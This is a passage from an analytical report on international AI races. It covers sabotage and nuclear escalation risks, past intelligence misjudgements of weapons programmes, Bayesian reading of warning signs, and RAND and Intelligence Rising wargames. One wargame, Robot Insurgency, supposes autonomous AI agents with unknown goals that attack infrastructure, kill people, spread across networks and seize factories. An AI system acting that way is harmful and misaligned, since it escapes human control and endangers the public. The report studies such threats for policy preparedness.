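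Public study also carries risks, however. Guancha acknowledges that a think tank's report is not government policy, but says that open talk of bombing Chinese data centres makes relations more hostile and that competition in technology is no reason for war. Headlines such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) blur the difference between examining an option and favouring it. Chinese officials who read them may decide to disperse and hide their projects, which would make an American misjudgement more likely. Washington could do the same analysis privately and set up a diplomatic channel with China that covers AGI, which Stokes also recommends.

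### How sabotage could lead to a nuclear crisis

Suppose State A secretly corrupts State B's training run in the third week. The crisis could end there if State B blames faulty equipment, or if it finds the intrusion and says nothing, as Syria did after losing its reactor. But State B can restart from a saved copy, so State A would soon have to decide whether to try again.

If State B finds the intrusion, it will search its other networks and may discover that State A has also entered its military systems. State A may have wanted only information, but State B can't be sure, because access that lets an intruder read messages may also let it block them. Rendall and colleagues also point to the opposite danger, that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already weakened it.

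State B might now attack State A's data centres in return. If the attack is limited, both states can still stop there, especially if State B explains what it is retaliating for and what it will do next. Iran did something similar in June 2025, when it gave warning of its missile attack on the American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within a day. Both governments could tell their publics that they had hit back, which helped. The ceasefire did not settle their dispute, and Iran and the United States were at war again by March 2026.

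Bombing State B's data centres would be the most dangerous step short of nuclear use. To reach them, State A might first attack radars and communications that also warn State B of a nuclear strike. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this entanglement, and he argues in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that an attack meant to help win a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear one. State B might respond by moving missile launchers out of their bases and sending submarines to sea to protect them, but to State A this would look like a nuclear power preparing its weapons hours after an attack.

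Either side might then bluff with a nuclear threat. State B could do so to stop further bombing, since its project can recover from one raid but not from monthly raids. State A would have to end its campaign or risk that the threat was real.

Because each attack delays the rival only briefly, State A would face this choice repeatedly. If, to use invented numbers, each round of strikes carried a 3 percent chance of nuclear use, and State A struck every three months for two years, the total risk over the eight rounds would be about 22 percent. A government that considers only the risk of the first strike will underestimate the danger of the whole policy.

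State A could lower the risk by staying away from networks that serve nuclear forces, saying exactly what it had attacked, and offering terms that State B could accept without giving up all its AI. It would have to arrange much of this before attacking. Wildeford and Delaney warn that a race to superintelligence could produce confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement are much less clear. In 1962 each side could see what the other wanted removed, and the United States privately agreed to withdraw its missiles from Turkey. A reconnaissance aircraft can confirm that State B has withdrawn a missile, but State B has no comparable way to show that it has deleted every copy of a model.

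## How intelligence services have misjudged secret weapons programmes

State A's crisis begins with an intelligence report, so its decision depends on how far it should believe that report. Governments have relied on similar reports about nuclear, biological and missile programmes since the Second World War. Researchers can now use declassified estimates and official inquiries to compare some of those reports with the facts.

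### Eight estimates and the facts

| Programme | What analysts believed | What was true | Error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1941–44 | Germany might be ahead of the Allies | Germany never got a reactor running | Too high | Analysts assumed Germany had used its head start |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Most likely in mid-1953 | First test in August 1949 | Too low | Trust in uranium figures and the American timetable |
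| Soviet long-range missiles, 1959 | 140 to 200 ready to launch by mid-1961 | Four launchers at one complex | Too high | Guesses about Soviet aims |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s and 1980s | A programme of modest size | Tens of thousands of staff | Too low | Concealment in civilian institutes |
| Iraqi atomic bomb, 1990 | Unlikely before the late 1990s | Much closer than that | Too low | Concealment |
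| Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, 2002 | Active programmes and large stockpiles | Neither | Too high | Overcorrection and bad sources |
| Indian nuclear test, 1998 | No test soon | Tests in May 1998 | Too low | Concealment and mirror-imaging |
| Libyan nuclear programme, 2003 | Centrifuges and uranium bought abroad, a bomb possible by 2007 | Right about the purchases, wrong about the date | Mostly sound | Spies inside the supplier's network |

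Three of these estimates were too high and four were too low, so State A can't correct its report by always adding or always subtracting a margin. The sample also makes intelligence services look worse than they are, because governments seldom hold inquiries into estimates that proved right.

Overestimating a rival's weapons programme can start a race. After chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, Allied scientists feared that Germany was already working on a bomb, and that fear helped to launch the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. In late 1944, American investigators learned from captured papers that German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. By then the American project was close to success, and it continued without its original justification. State A could make the same mistake by speeding up its AI work in response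 to a false report.

### Judging a rival by one's own experience

Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a foreign government thinks or works as one's own would, contributed greatly to the errors in American forecasts of the Soviet bomb. In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that further analysis made the forecasts more precise but less accurate. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, written in July 1948, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Analysts repeated that forecast five days before the Soviet test.

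American analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would need about as long as the United States had needed to get from a small reactor to a bomb. But Soviet scientists already knew that a bomb would work, and they had help from German specialists, published American research and spies. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, the analysts did not yet know how deeply those spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. For similar reasons, a state behind in AI could move faster than the leader did, so the leader's history is a poor guide to how long a follower will need.

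U.S. analysts had seen few Soviet missiles, so they calculated how many missiles Soviet planners would want. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a secret 1959 estimate by the U.S. Intelligence Board, a committee of intelligence chiefs, calls its judgement of Soviet goals its "critical feature". The Board asked whether Soviet leaders might gain enough of an advantage in 1961 to impose their will on the United States. Most members thought a crash programme unlikely, but the Air Force's intelligence chief believed that the Soviet Union wanted "decisive military superiority" and forecast 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964.

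The following spring, a small group of analysts reported that they could find only one operational missile site, the test range at Tyuratam. Reconnaissance satellites eventually settled the argument. A later American estimate, published by the State Department, put the total deployment of the first Soviet model at four launchers. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird note that the real gap favoured the United States. They blame the overestimate on Soviet secrecy, scarce information, biased analysis and Soviet boasts that successful missile tests made believable.

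Mirror-imaging also contributed to the surprise over India. The Hindu nationalist BJP had campaigned in 1998 on a promise to make India a nuclear power. American officials expected it to behave like a Western party, which might drop such a promise once it faced the economic cost. The new government ordered the tests within weeks of taking office.

### Thin evidence and deliberate deception

Analysts sometimes had good evidence and discounted it. In 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only three to five tons a year. The calcium had no plausible use except in refining uranium, and each month's supply was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium metal. But analysts trusted pre-war surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union lacked the ore for such a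 large programme. Steury suggests that many of them, being scientists, were unused to relying on secret sources. The Soviet Union had meanwhile found usable ore in the Urals.

In 2002 American intelligence agencies put too much trust in a bad source. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, part of an official American inquiry, found that nearly all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Intelligence officials developed serious doubts about him before the war but never told Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was preparing to present the case against Iraq to the United Nations. The president's daily briefings added to the problem by carrying repeated reports on the same subject, which looked like mounting confirmation even when they all came from a single source.

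India's deception was more methodical. Clark (2021) describes how engineers worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual places by dawn, so that satellite photographs would show nothing new. They hid shafts under camouflage netting, and scientists travelled in small groups under false names. In 1995 the United States had given India some idea of what to hide by using evidence of test preparations to talk it out of a test. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* cites press reporting that this may have helped India conceal its later work. State A would run the same risk if it supported a warning with details of what it had seen, because State B might learn which signs to remove instead of stopping.

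The Soviet biological weapons programme is closer to the AI case because it used facilities that also had civilian purposes. Satellite photographs of a fermentation plant can't show whether it makes vaccines or weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments had suspected a weapons programme, but they did not grasp its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

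### Correcting for the last mistake

As of November 1990, American analysts had found no formal, coordinated Iraqi nuclear weapons programme and thought a bomb unlikely before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been trying several ways to enrich uranium. The discovery embarrassed the analysts and made them more inclined to assume that Iraq was hiding something.

The assumption was reasonable at first, given Iraq's record of lying to inspectors, but the commission says it "hardened into a presumption", so that analysts began to demand proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. Most agencies thought that some aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for uranium centrifuges, although they had exactly the same dimensions as the tubes in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover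 story. According to Time's summary of the CIA's own later review, because Saddam Hussein had lied before, the agency believed he was still lying.

This kind of reasoning would be especially dangerous in State A's crisis. If State B admitted inspectors and they found nothing, an analyst already convinced that State B had a secret project would conclude that the real project was somewhere else.

In 1997, American analysts thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they could not say whether that period had already started. An estimate of eight weeks has the same weakness if nobody knows which stage State B has reached.

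Investigators disagree about the part politics played. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the intelligence services "dead wrong" about Iraq but found no sign that they had distorted the evidence, and every analyst denied having changed a judgement under pressure. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) was unconvinced, pointing out that the same managers and methods had produced more cautious and more accurate estimates from 1998 to 2001, before the findings suddenly became more alarming and more certain in 2002. It also noted that the commission itself quoted an intelligence officer as saying the Energy Department's position on Iraq's nuclear programme "made sense politically but not substantively".

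Both accounts could be right. A government preparing for war may never order analysts to change a conclusion, but it can make some errors much more damaging to their careers than others. The commission recommended that leaders instead press analysts to explain how much they don't know.

### Why the Libyan estimate was better

The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Libya describes most of the American intelligence work on Libya as a success. American intelligence had penetrated the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad, and knew by 2000 that centrifuge equipment was going to Libya. The seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts helped to persuade Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, to give up his nuclear programme in December 2003. Inspectors later confirmed most of what analysts had believed about Libya's purchases.

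The analysts had also been willing to change their minds about Libya, which they had long regarded as incompetent. When new information arrived in 1999 and 2000, they reviewed their assumptions and held workshops on alternative explanations.

Even so, they misjudged what Libya could do with its equipment. In 2001 they moved their estimate of the earliest date Libya could have a bomb from 2015 to 2007, and inspections later showed that 2007 had been unrealistic. The commission says that analysts often confused buying parts with being able to make them work. They also gave dates by which Libya *could* have a bomb without saying how likely this was. An analyst who judges State B's AI progress by counting its chips could make both mistakes.

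### What outsiders can see of an AI project

Large data centres are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and chip purchases leave traces in the supply chain. An analyst can use this evidence to make a fair estimate of a project's computing power, but it is much harder to learn what the project is doing with that power.

If State B moved half of its chips from customer service to AI research, the buildings would look the same and might use about as much electricity. A better training method might be a few pages of code. METR needed inside access to judge how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and a foreign intelligence service would have to get such information from spies or intercepted messages.

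Indirect signs may help, such as a company ceasing to release models, rationing its customers' access or forbidding its researchers to publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on fission. He correctly inferred that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin. But an AI company might impose such restrictions because it had run short of chips, changed its business plan or begun to worry about theft.

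Jason Ross Arnold used such difficulties to criticise MAIM in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argued that states would watch chips, computing power and data centres, and could miss advances in algorithms, model design and the efficient use of data. The United States might, for example, respond with sabotage when China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, or overlook a new model design that let China reach superintelligence first.

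Arnold raised three further problems. Progress might come too quickly for intelligence services to report it in time. Research is spread across many companies and sites, so they have more targets to watch. Spying can also raise tensions, because the access a state needs to monitor a rival's project would also let it steal the project's secrets. He thought American companies' weak security made them easier to watch than Chinese ones, although many Chinese companies publish their models. If so, an American government would find it harder to monitor a secret Chinese project than China would to monitor an American one.

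He also expected states to spread false information to make their AI look less advanced. Khrushchev did the opposite when he exaggerated the size of his missile force. A government that fears sabotage has good reason to look weak, so a threat like MAIM's may make the information it depends on less reliable.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Arnold that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a government that has promised to sabotage a dangerous project has to act on its estimate, so it can tolerate less doubt than one that has made no such promise. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope to use AI to help inspect data centres, but as Arnold had pointed out, tools that are still in development can't help if a crisis comes first.

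CNAS recommends that the United States track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models. This would reveal more than counting chips, but outsiders can test only the models they can use. CNAS finds it hard to tell how far China is pursuing AGI. It describes Chinese policy as a mix of approaches in which AGI is becoming more important but is not yet the central aim. Analysts can therefore disagree about State B's intentions as well as its progress.

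### How well outsiders have judged Chinese AI

The best-known surprise came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that R1 showed the gap between American and Chinese AI to be much narrower than many had expected. Some Americans had believed that China could imitate but not innovate, much as analysts had once dismissed Libya. Arnold cites a report that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggests that intelligence agencies had given them little warning.

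Much of the evidence had been public. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, and in December it published V3, the model on which it built R1. Like the calcium from Bitterfeld, this evidence did not fit what people believed about the other side's limits.

Some observers then overreacted. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. Many commentators treated this as the cost of the whole effort, although it left out earlier research and the purchase of chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips.

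American progress has also surprised people in China. JPMorganChase reports that some there called Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, a "reverse DeepSeek". The bank adds that neither government has much reason to reveal its progress or its difficulties. Even when a model is published, outsiders may not know basic facts such as which chips it was trained on. DeepSeek reportedly trained its later V4 model on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. If so, counting imported chips is a less reliable way to judge Chinese AI.

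Outsiders can now test a Chinese model within days of its release, but not models that China keeps private. Intelligence agencies' forecasts are also secret, so nobody outside government can yet say whether the agencies have done better than the public.

### What one warning sign is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose State A's analysts initially put the chance that State B is close to an intelligence explosion at 5 percent. They then see a warning sign, perhaps a sudden halt to publication, that appears in 80 percent of cases where a rival is close and 20 percent of cases where it is not.

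Imagine 1,000 situations like this. The rival is close in 50 of them, and the sign appears in 40 of those. It is not close in the other 950, but the sign appears in 190 of those as well. The sign therefore appears 230 times and is right 40 times:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17 percent.

The warning has more than tripled the probability, but it is still false about five times out of six. Other assumptions give very different results:

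| Assumption changed | Chance that State B is close |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| The sign appears in every true case | 21% |
| The sign appears in only 2% of false cases | 68% |
| Analysts start at 30% instead of 5% | 63% |
| A second, independent sign of the same quality appears | 46% |
| The sign does not appear | 1% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching every true case. The starting estimate also matters, because two honest analysts who begin with different ones could see the same sign and put the chance at 17 percent and 63 percent. An analyst recovering from an embarrassing underestimate is likely to start too high. But a low starting estimate is not always right. Given METR's findings, Chinese analysts assessing Anthropic would have grounds for starting above 5 percent.

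Deception makes both seeing and not seeing the sign weaker evidence. If State B could hide the sign so that it appeared in only 25 percent of true cases, seeing it would raise the probability from 5 percent to about 6 percent, and not seeing it would lower the probability by less than half a percentage point.

A 17 percent chance that State B is near success would not justify sabotage. If State A attacked whenever it saw this sign, more than four-fifths of its attacks would hit projects that were nowhere near success. Using the earlier illustrative chances of 30 percent that success would be decisive and 40 percent that State B would exploit it, State A's risk of being exploited is about 2 percent. Under Patell and Guest's rule, State A should attack only if it would lose less than about one-fiftieth as much from attacking as from being exploited.

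But 17 percent is too high to ignore. It would justify steps that do little harm if the warning is false, such as assigning more analysts, protecting submarines and power grids, and privately asking State B for an explanation. It would also justify spending some of the eight weeks looking for a second sign from a source independent of the first, because finding one would raise the probability to 46 percent and not finding one would lower it to 5 percent.

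## Exercises in which officials respond to a sudden AI advance

If there were a 17 percent chance that State B was close to an intelligence explosion, State A's leaders would have to make a decision that no government has yet faced. Researchers can study such decisions by giving people with government experience an invented crisis and recording what they recommend. RAND has done this many times in a series called Day After AGI.

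### How a Day After exercise works

Most of the exercises about national security imitate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group within the US National Security Council that advises the president in a crisis. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the format in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Ten to sixteen participants play the committee's members for two hours, with no preparation. Each represents the interests of an assigned office but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the national security advisor and runs the meeting.

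In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about an AI crisis, then answers questions. Participants work out what the news means for national security, discuss options their fictional staffs have prepared, and advise the president on what to do. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. The facilitator then asks them to judge their earlier advice. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

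The events take place 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the script says otherwise, participants assume that politics, technology and the country's known weaknesses are much as they are today.

RAND wants each exercise to show what participants most needed to know, what capabilities they wished the government had, and what plans they wished someone had already written. Note-takers record what participants say on these points and what their discussion implies. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario. RAND runs the series because it believes AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to settle its policy in advance, so much of that policy will probably emerge from crises.

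In October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

Of the 50 participants in the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe, seven were current or former government principals and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. Everyone in one group had government experience, but only one of the twelve people in another did.

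### Two Moonshots

The scenario closest to State A's crisis is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

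According to Predd and colleagues, participants had to judge whether the technical claims were true. China's timetable was based on the assumption that a huge programme could produce AGI in a year. The company had chosen the threshold on which its claim depended, and it stood to gain if the government believed the claim.

Participants also debated what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. The government could hand over data within days, but new power stations would probably be finished too late to affect a 12-month race.

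Much of the disagreement was about how exactly the United States would be worse off if China reached AGI first. Participants wanted a way to find out quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. Their views on this affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make the military relationship with China less stable. Participants who expected a lasting advantage had much more reason to accept that danger than those who expected China's lead to disappear within months.

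Participants also differed over which threat was worse. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. The models of Abraham and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues predict a similar split, because in both, a state has more reason to hold back if it expects a worse catastrophe. But the exercises can't show that concern about safety caused the more conciliatory advice. Some participants may have favoured a deal with China for other reasons and found that the safety argument supported it.

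Participants also disagreed about how much time was available, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require AI to match people at every intellectual task, while others stress its ability to reach superhuman levels quickly. Two advisers who agreed on every fact about the company's system could therefore give the president opposite advice. One using the first definition could treat the company's announcement as the start of a long period of adjustment, while one using the second might think the government had only days to respond.

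Participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its usual processes. State A, for example, might have to skip a legal review, a consultation with allies or a second opinion on the intelligence. Skipping the second opinion would do the most harm, because State A's report is no more likely to be right than wrong.

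In the second turn, the United States moves out of State A's position and, if the American company is right, into State B's. China's government then has the most reason for alarm. Nationalising the company, funding it generously or giving it classified data might seem prudent in Washington, but Beijing would take any of these steps as a sign that the American government believed the company's claim.

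### Cyber Surprise

In the Cyber Surprise scenario, which RAND reported on in March 2026, China already has a new AI for cyber operations that outclasses American defences. Participants leaned towards acquiring the AI or disrupting it.

Stealing a copy of China's system would narrow the gap without necessarily damaging anything in China, and American defenders could study the copy to learn which weaknesses it exploits. Disrupting the system might protect American networks sooner, but if the operation failed or only partly worked, China could use the system to retaliate. China could also mistake an attempted theft for the first stage of sabotage, since both begin with breaking into Chinese networks.

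The participants' preference is some evidence that governments would be tempted to interfere with a rival's AI, as both supporters and critics of MAIM believe. But the scenario gives the participants an unusually strong reason to act, because the Chinese system exists and clearly threatens American networks, whereas State A has only a forecast that State B will soon have something dangerous.

### Choosing a response before knowing who attacked

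Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack that takes control of autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread through computer networks worldwide and begun to take over factories.

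In all four runs, participants spent part of the first turn discussing who was to blame. The answer determined what they wanted to do, and above all how they wanted to treat China:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act before China can move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition | Welcome member |
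| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

Participants saw these responses as incompatible. The United States could hardly rush forces to the Taiwan Strait while asking China to help it shut down infected networks. Suppose advisers thought there was a 60 percent chance that China was responsible and a 40 percent chance that a rogue AI was. Mobilising against China would fit the likelier explanation, but it would have a 40 percent chance of antagonising the government whose help the United States most needed.

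Participants said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones, so uncertainty did not always make them more cautious. They also worried that China or another state might exploit the confusion, and asked for ways to deter this.

Participants listed three measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. State A could take similar steps while it checked its report on State B, although isolating data centres would interrupt its own AI work.

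In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. If the infected data centre were in China, Chinese leaders could easily mistake either step for an attack on their AI industry. All four groups thought cooperation with China would be vital and saw value in setting up a back channel (a private line of communication outside normal diplomacy) before a crisis.

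If a training run failed during the eight weeks, State B would also have trouble identifying the cause. It could be faulty chips, sabotage by State A or someone else, or the model itself. A government that already expected sabotage would probably suspect State A first, and might retaliate for an accident.

### Who can check what the developer says

The need for independent technical advice comes up in very different scenarios. Girven lists credible technical verification first among the common themes of Two Moonshots. In Robot Insurgency, participants wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, trace it to its origin or owner, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They were unsure whether the government could build this capability itself, because most of the experts work for private companies.

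*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing. The officials could not reliably assess the model's risks themselves and had to depend on what the developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product.

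In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model with similar abilities and few safeguards. The officials had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer, but it was no use against a model that anyone could download. This result is discouraging for a government trying to end a standoff over AI, because even if State B agreed to pause its leading project, another developer could release a model that made the pause less valuable.

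The problem would probably be just as hard outside an exercise. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic, while the participants in Robot Insurgency had to advise the president again after one fictional week. A standing team with technical staff and agreed access to AI companies would help a government judge its own industry much faster, but would do less to settle a claim about a foreign project.

### Plans that nobody has written

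Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted a plan for identifying compromised systems and shutting them down, and said the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the means to carry it out. Most of the systems belong to private companies, and some come from abroad, so the government would need arrangements with their owners and manufacturers. Participants also asked for backups for finance, food and health care, and for rules on when and how to use force against an AI agent.

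Participants did not agree on every plan. In two runs, some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Officials would be better prepared to settle this question if they had discussed it before an emergency.

The European officials had no agreed threshold for when a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. Thresholds were also an issue in the ten exercises that Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held with 119 participants for *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and starts a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants had to consider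 which actions would call for deterrence or escalation, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them.

RAND's method makes missing plans easy to find, because the note-takers look for plans and capabilities that participants want. Few people would leave a simulated catastrophe saying that the government was fully prepared, so the specific gaps they identify are more informative than a general complaint that it was unprepared. A government can check whether it has a back channel to China, a threshold for declaring a crisis or a legal way to shut down a data centre, even if it doesn't believe that any of the scenarios is likely.

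### Pressure to act faster than government can

Two Moonshots provides the clearest evidence that participants would bypass normal procedure, since the aggressive responses they favoured depended on doing so. Participants in other scenarios were similarly short of time, even where they did not explicitly propose bypassing procedure. Robot Insurgency groups wanted plans for rapid diplomacy because they doubted they could set up the necessary channels within the scenario's short deadlines. The Europeans found that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

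Economic disruption could add to this pressure. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. Participants in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace workers much faster than existing safety nets could absorb them. The study concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. The same few senior officials in State A might therefore have to handle mass unemployment at home and a confrontation with State B at the same time.

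Governments can prepare to decide quickly without abandoning checks. State A could settle in advance who must review the intelligence, how long they have and which actions they can authorise without a full meeting. If it waited until the report arrived, the officials most convinced of the danger would be arguing for fewer checks just when a false alarm could do the most harm.

### No opposing team

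RAND writes both turns of these exercises beforehand. The second-turn briefing can surprise participants, but it doesn't depend on what they recommended in the first turn. RAND sometimes calls the exercises games, but they have no opposing team to respond to the participants' moves, unlike RAND's Breakwater games, where rival players do.

Suppose a group in Robot Insurgency blames China and recommends sending forces to the Taiwan Strait. A week later in the story, its members learn that rogue AI agents were responsible and that they need China's help. In a real crisis, China would have seen the American forces coming and might have put its own on alert, cut off talks or started looking for American intruders in its networks. The group can admit its first recommendation was a mistake, but it doesn't have to negotiate with a Chinese government that has spent the week preparing for war.

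Two Moonshots has the same gap. Participants can recommend slowing China's programme without finding out whether China would retaliate, hide the programme or speed it up. Those who prefer an understanding with China don't find out whether China would accept one or what it would ask for in return. The exercises therefore show more about how American advisers reach a first decision than about what would happen after the other side responded.

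## Games in which rival teams move against each other

Games with rival teams include an opponent, which RAND's exercises lack. The best-documented one is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed from a free-form role-play first tried in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

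### How Intelligence Rising works

Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the United States, China, an American technology company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. A game takes about four and a half hours. Each turn covers two years, in which a team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything from a treaty to a blockade, and decides which AI research to pursue. Teams commit to their moves before they know what the others have chosen, and they can keep some moves secret.

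The facilitator then decides what happens, using judgement, dice and each team's scores for soft power, hard power (military strength) and cyber power. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls when teams commit hostile acts against each other or when problems caused by new AI products go unsolved.

AI advances through four levels of a "technology tree", in which basic research at one level unlocks the next. One branch covers language and modelling the world, and the other covers learning by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top level is "radically transformative AI", which in the game is either AGI that pursues goals or a broad set of AI services. A team that deploys such a system usually rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

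### What the facilitators saw

Companies almost always raced when their research was public. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their own effort into new capabilities and turned to safety just before deployment. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many players knew and worried about AI risk.

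That offer came at the end of the game, when waiting could mean losing. Teams that paused earlier, before anyone had reached the top level, often got better results. State A would therefore have a better chance of persuading State B to stop if it tried some months before a breakthrough rather than in the final week.

In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching the top level. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that fell behind sometimes resorted to military action. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give a milder example, a cyber operation in which China and Tencent try to halt Alphabet's research or steal the result. But some teams used conventional force, and a few games included nuclear weapons.

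Another motive for some of these attacks, besides fear of domination, was that the leading companies were neglecting safety. China attacked for this reason more often when two American companies were racing each other. State A could therefore have a reason to attack even if it trusted State B's intentions, because it might not trust State B's engineers to develop AI safely.

Military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It destroyed data centres, deprived the world of AI researchers and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy quickly before they were attacked again. Cyber build-ups seemed more destabilising than military ones, possibly because teams could hide the cyber ones.

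Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Late in the game, one side often led in AI while the other led in cyber power, so a single theft in the last turn could erase a lead that had taken years to build. Even companies and governments that pooled their defences could lose to an unlucky roll.

Chips became a cause of conflict in most games. In about a third of the more recent ones, China's need for computing power was the main reason for its moves against Taiwan, and its forces seized the factories of TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips. This set American companies back a long way but did not stop them. Blockades and other disruptions also slowed AI development and made the rivals trust each other less. Such pressure would come too late for State A, since State B already has its chips.

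Good outcomes almost always required coordination between rivals. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology together, and usually at least one team broke it. This can happen even when most teams are honest. If four teams each have an 80 percent chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that at least one breaks it is 59 percent. Agreements drafted hurriedly near the end of a game did badly, while the best results followed years of building trust and strict checks on compliance.

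The facilitators also came to think it was critical to guarantee that whoever won the race would leave other states their independence. Without that guarantee, the side that was behind could see a rival's deployment as a threat to its existence. State B could offer State A such a guarantee, but it would run into the commitment problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that making the guarantee credible would require technical measures built into the AI itself and some oversight by the other side to confirm they were there.

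These findings depend on the facilitators' memories. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Their "quite a few" and "usually" can't be turned into percentages.

### A standoff, move by move

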